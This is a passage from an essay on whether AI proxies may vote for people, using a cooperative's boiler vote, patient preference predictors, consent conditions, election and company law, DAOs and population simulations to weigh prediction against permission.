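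If a proposal needs the support of most members, rather than most of those voting, abstaining has the same effect as voting against. A proxy should therefore explain what abstaining would do and let the person choose in advance what happens when she doesn't reply. It should also distinguish a lack of evidence about her view from evidence that she is undecided. That may be difficult, since *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained separately for each person or party had trouble with neutral answers. Outsiders may also try to manipulate a proxy, so it is safer to confirm an important vote with the person even when the proxy seems sure.

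### How the questions shape the answer

When the agent asks a person for their view, the framing of the question can distort the answer. Low and Duys give the example of a Habermolt deliberation on banning social media for people under 15. A parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers may do online. The agent also decides what to save in the memory file and how to interpret a vague reply, so one leading question could affect many later votes.

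The boiler question could go wrong in the same way. "Should the board replace the boiler before it breaks?" reminds the member of her belief in early repairs, while "Would you pay 8% more to replace a boiler that works?" reminds her of the bill. Both are accurate, but a better question would give her the price and the risk together, or use the ballot's wording. For an important vote, the proxy could ask both versions some days apart, though this would double the time she spends answering. If her answers differed, it should record that her view is unsettled instead of keeping the later answer.

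The proxy should also not tell her its prediction before she answers, because she might simply agree with it. When Chan and colleagues checked their digital twins' answers, they hid each prediction until the participant had answered.

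## Does a correct prediction give the AI a right to vote for you?

A proxy could predict all of the cooperative member's votes and still have no right to cast them. Suppose a neighbour correctly guesses that she would vote for the boiler, takes the ballot paper from her letterbox and returns it marked "in favour". The count is the same as if she had voted, but the cooperative should reject the ballot because she never allowed him to vote for her. If she had appointed her sister, who then misremembered their conversation and voted against, the ballot would be valid even though it didn't match her view.

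The neighbour would have no more right to vote for the member if he guessed correctly 99% of the time than if he guessed correctly 70% of the time. Accuracy still matters because it helps the member decide whether to appoint a proxy and whether to keep it.

### Patients who can't answer

The closest debate to this one is about patients who can no longer make decisions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She depends on artificial feeding and left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

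In many countries, relatives in this position must use substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that this decision is the right one. An algorithm can help only with the factual question.

Relatives often answer that question wrongly. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would survey many people about imaginary medical cases and use the answers of demographically similar people to predict a patient's choice. Critics objected that this ignored the patient's own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), an LLM fine-tuned on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social-media posts, health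 records and answers to questionnaires. A P4 might predict that S would want further feeding even if most women like her would refuse it.

The P4 would also estimate how the patient wanted others to make the decision, including how much say her family should have, and how certain she was. It was only a proposal in 2024, but two of its critics have since helped build a prototype using other machine-learning methods. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prototype was up to 70.6% accurate, at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy.

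Earp and colleagues want people to choose in advance whether doctors may use a P4, which data it may draw on and how much weight it should have. For patients who never made that choice, their 2024 proposal lists four options: ask the relatives for permission, use only public information, go ahead without consent, or don't use the P4. It doesn't recommend one, and even a perfectly accurate P4 wouldn't settle which option to choose.

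In *It is not about autonomy* (2024), the ethicist Marco Annoni doubts that a P4 could respect a patient's autonomy at all. He argues that respecting autonomy means more than delivering the "right" treatment. If matching a patient's values were enough, he warns, a doctor could secretly give a placebo to a competent patient who would probably have preferred one. Annoni still thinks a P4 could help honour a patient's identity and ease the burden on relatives.

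Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that the placebo example doesn't follow, because a competent patient's current choice has "clear priority" over anything inferred about her values. Her earlier values become the best guide only when she can't choose.

That reply defends the P4 but weakens the case for a proxy that votes without permission. S can't answer, while the cooperative member can usually find ten minutes to answer. S's doctors also can't avoid a decision, because they must either continue the feeding or stop it. If the member were in a coma on the day of the boiler vote, however, the cooperative could record that she hadn't voted.

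A person's current choice should also take priority when her proxy disagrees with it. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) asks whether preference predictors could lead doctors to overrule even competent patients, though it doesn't recommend this. It could be tempting to overrule voters too, because a very good proxy might reflect a wavering person's underlying view better than her latest answer does. But if the member votes against the boiler herself, her ballot should count, even if the proxy predicts, on good evidence, that she would vote differently next week.

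### Reading her words instead of predicting her choice

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that nobody needs a P4, an LLM fine-tuned on a patient's writing to predict which treatment she would want. If the patient left evidence of her wishes, her family and doctors should read it themselves, because fine-tuning discards the date, the audience and any sign that she was joking. If she left none, the LLM predicts her wishes from patterns in other people's writing but still sounds like her.

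Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's writing for relevant statements, sort them into those for and against a treatment, and show them word for word with their dates and sources. The patient's relatives would then decide with the doctors.

This argument doesn't adequately account for evidence that implies a view without stating it, as Park and colleagues' interview transcripts often did. People can infer such views from retrieved passages too, but they may miss a pattern spread over hundreds of posts.

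For the cooperative, a retrieval system could show the member three of her old posts about repairs and charges next to the boiler proposal. She would then cast the vote herself, so the AI would not need authority to vote for her. But she would have to do some of the work she appointed a proxy to avoid.

### What should permission include?

A voter, unlike S, can choose to give up a decision. *AI4People*, an ethical framework for AI, describes autonomy as including the power to decide whether to decide, and calls for a balance between the decisions people keep and those they hand to machines. On this view, the member can exercise her autonomy by appointing a proxy. For her permission to mean much, it should meet at least these conditions:

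- *Informed consent.* She knows what the proxy reads about her, who runs it and how often it has been wrong about her in practice votes.
- *Limited scope.* She can let it vote on repairs but not on selling the garden.
- *Notice.* She learns how it intends to vote early enough to stop it.
- *Revocation.* She can dismiss it at any time, and the cooperative stops accepting its ballots.
- *Responsibility.* A named person or company has to answer for mistakes.

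It is less clear whether the member can give informed consent to a system she can't inspect. If a developer has fine-tuned the model, nobody can reliably trace a vote back to the posts that influenced it. But she can't inspect her sister's brain either, and Earp and colleagues warn against a double standard, because we don't expect relatives to explain fully how they arrived at their view of what a patient wants.

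But she has known her sister for decades, can question her and can expect her to feel bad about breaking a promise. The company behind a proxy could replace its LLM overnight, and the member could then infer little about the new one from her experience with the old one. Her consent should therefore rest on evidence she can check, such as a list of practice votes in which she recorded her own view first. Her consent should lapse if the company changes the model substantially.

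With those protections, consent to a system she can't inspect seems enough for ordinary cooperative votes. Otherwise, we would forbid her a risk she may take with any human proxy. But revocation protects her less than it seems to, since few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents. An expiry date would help, because the proxy would stop unless she renewed it.

She also can't consent on behalf of her neighbours, who would be bound by the result if hundreds of proxies made the same error. The cooperative would also have to agree to accept AI ballots. L2BEAT objected to Event Horizon because the Arbitrum DAO had never given that agreement.

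### What the law allows

Voters can't appoint a proxy in a German federal election, because section 14 of the Federal Elections Act lets each voter vote only once and only personally. Article 38 of the constitution, which Weisbrod cites in training slides for polling officers, also requires elections to be general, direct, free, equal and secret.

Adrian's *Ist ein Wahlrecht ab Geburt rechtlich möglich?* reports the prevailing legal view that Germany would need a constitutional amendment to let parents vote for their children. Adrian favours such an amendment, arguing that it would serve the principles of German elections better than excluding children does. An AI proxy for adults would probably face at least as high a legal barrier, because adults can vote for themselves.

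The United Kingdom makes exceptions. For example, a voter who can't get to the polling station because she is ill or away can appoint another person to vote for her.

Company law is much more permissive. Under the British Companies Act, in the text that Chartered Accountants Ireland reproduces, a shareholder may appoint "another person" as a proxy to attend, speak and vote at a meeting. *Companies Act 2006, Section 324A* (2006) requires the proxy to follow any instructions from the shareholder. The rules resemble several of the conditions for a valid permission:

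- Model rules on Company Law Club require a written notice that names the proxy and the meeting, so the authority has a limited scope.
- A company with publicly traded shares may ask for evidence of the proxy's identity and instructions, according to rules that Better Regulation publishes.
- For one special type of company, Better Regulation's *Regulation 144 Proxies* lets a vote stand after the shareholder has dismissed the proxy, unless the company received notice beforehand.

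An LLM isn't a legal person, so it probably doesn't count as "another person" whom a shareholder can appoint as her proxy. But she could appoint a human proxy and have an AI draft the instructions. If she approved the draft, the instructions would plainly be hers. If the AI sent them without showing her, a court might have to decide whether she had given any instructions.

DAOs set their own rules, largely in software. The software accepts a ballot signed with the right digital key, so Event Horizon's agents can vote without being legal persons. The signature shows that the agent had access to the voting power, but it doesn't show what the user allowed the agent to do.

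Estonia plans to record that kind of permission. In June 2026, its prime minister announced official digital identities for AI agents. In *Built for Delegation*, a personal essay and not a statement of government policy, Ilves (2026) explains that the plan would give agents no new rights or legal personhood. Some headlines nevertheless presented the announcement as granting them legal rights.

Estonia already records people's authority to act for one another. An accountant logs in to the tax office's system as herself, and the system records which client she acts for, what she may do and when her authority ends. But an AI agent that uses the client's login looks exactly like the client in the system. Under the design Ilves describes, each person could request a separate machine identity tied to her own. Her software would act through it, with a record of what she had authorised and for how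 long. A cooperative could use that record to check that a proxy had permission to vote on repairs until December, but not to check whether the member would have voted the same way.

### Is a vote a judgement or a report?

Even if the law allowed an AI to vote for a member and she consented, there would be reasons to want her to vote herself. One is that her vote helps decide what happens to her neighbours, and she shares responsibility for the result, whereas a survey answer only records what she thinks. Someone who correctly predicts that she will apologise hasn't apologised for her, and a correct prediction of her vote may likewise not count as her voting.

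A similar disagreement exists in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which requires people to make their own decisions, from autonomy as authenticity, which requires decisions to fit their preferences. A doctor who believes in authenticity would think better predictions help a patient's autonomy, while one who believes in sovereignty would think that neither an excellent prediction nor a relative's guess does.

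The best defence of proxies is that choosing whom to trust is itself a judgement. When the member follows the retired electrician's advice on rewiring, nobody thinks she has given up her vote. This argument works well for someone who tells her proxy what matters to her and checks its record now and then, but badly for someone who accepted the default settings six years ago.

### What would meetings lose?

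People also change their minds when they argue with one another. At the meeting, the member might hear a neighbour explain that he can't afford 8% more, and she might decide to propose spreading the cost. If a proxy voted for her instead, it could use a transcript of his remarks to revise its prediction, but her own view would not change, and he would never hear her answer.

If a member would have stayed at home anyway, her proxy takes nothing away from the meeting. The harm would come from members who used to attend and now rely on their proxies instead. A cooperative could check for this by comparing attendance before and after it introduced proxies.

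In the AI Frontiers excerpt, Schneier and Sanders suggest that we might accept forgetting how to drive if AI did it for us, but probably not forgetting how to run a democracy. They also fear that people will come to believe an AI's account of what they want. If that happened to the member, a test comparing her proxy's predictions with her answers would show higher accuracy, because she would have adopted the proxy's opinions.

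On the other side, they point out that we already leave most decisions to institutions we barely understand, and that poorer people often vote less. Equal access to proxies might narrow the gap in turnout, but it wouldn't ensure equally good representation, since Peng and colleagues' digital twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes.

Human delegates can fail voters too. NEAR's token holders found that delegates with large holdings hardly voted. A voter who dislikes her member of parliament may have to wait years for an election, but she could dismiss an AI proxy the same day. This is an advantage only if she notices that something is wrong.

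We also don't know how many people without a voice would want an AI to speak for them. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) cites a poll in which only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively, but someone can dislike AI and still want help with forty ballots a year. Earp and colleagues cite a medical study in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Opinions about delegation may depend heavily on what people know about the alternatives. A useful survey would therefore tell respondents how accurate a proxy is and ask separately about advice, votes they approve and automatic votes.

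### Secrecy and coercion

A secret ballot stops the member's landlord from checking how she voted. If her proxy's ballot is equally secret, she can't check it either. If the proxy gives her a receipt showing how it voted, the landlord can demand to see it. The member could compare the proxy's practice ballots with her own views and leave the real ones secret, but this would show only how well the proxy usually predicts her, not whether the operator had changed the ballot that counted.

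The model of her values creates further risks even if nobody sees her ballots. A landlord with a copy could use it to predict how she would vote on a rent increase he hasn't announced. A campaign could test a thousand messages on it to find one that would change her mind. Someone who forced her to edit her settings could also control every later vote, while intimidation on polling day influences only one.

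In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes an AI delegate for every citizen. In response to worries about privacy, Lavi argues that armies and banks keep their most sensitive secrets on computers, that people have become used to sharing their political views online, and that they may have less need to hide those views from the state in a democracy where power is spread so widely.

The second reply leaves out the many people who don't post about politics, some of whom may want privacy. The third leaves out landlords, employers and relatives, who can punish people for their votes in any democracy. Good security helps against thieves, and Earp and colleagues suggest running a model on a person's own computer so that no company receives her data, but neither measure would protect the member from a husband who knows the password.

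Lavi considers power the hardest problem. A government would have to organise the system and then hand much of its own power to it, and leaders who have fought for power rarely want to do that.

### Simulating people who never agreed

An organisation with good models of its members might not let them vote at all, even by proxy. If digital twins of a town's residents showed 52% support for a plan, the council could decide that a referendum was unnecessary, and predictions would replace the vote without any AI casting a ballot.

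Luo and colleagues are concerned with this kind of use, in which officials simulate whole populations to help them choose policies. In one of their examples, a government could use a simulation of how immigrants behave to design better housing or health services, or to find the harshest way of enforcing deportations. A more accurate simulation would help with both. They also doubt that anyone can properly validate a forecast of what people would have done under a policy that never took effect.

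Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions. First, officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. The historical data on these groups partly reflects past discrimination, so a model could match the data perfectly and still misrepresent the people. Luo and colleagues want developers to compare results with what the community reports and to state what the model can't capture.

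Second, nobody should simulate a population without its participation. The people concerned should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before developers build the model, not just comment on the finished simulation. They should also have a formal chance to challenge the results before those results affect policy.

The third precondition is accountability. The official record should show who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who checked it. The checker should be independent of the body that commissioned the simulation, and people harmed by a decision should have a way to contest it. Otherwise, the developer, the commissioning body and the policymaker can each blame the others.

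Nobody has yet shown that these proposals prevent harm. They also concern populations, so they apply only partly to a proxy that one person has chosen. Her consent meets some of the need for participation, but it doesn't settle who is to blame if the proxy votes against her wishes. The company may blame her settings, and she may blame a model that she couldn't inspect.

Researchers sometimes state the limits of their own simulations. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026), which simulated how opinions on transport policy change, warns readers not to treat its results as an accurate reflection of real citizens' beliefs. Luo and colleagues worry that such warnings get lost once a simulation enters the policy record, and that later studies may treat its results as established and calibrate new models against them. The same could happen to the cooperative member if her proxy stored its guess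 about the boiler as her opinion and used it to predict her next vote.
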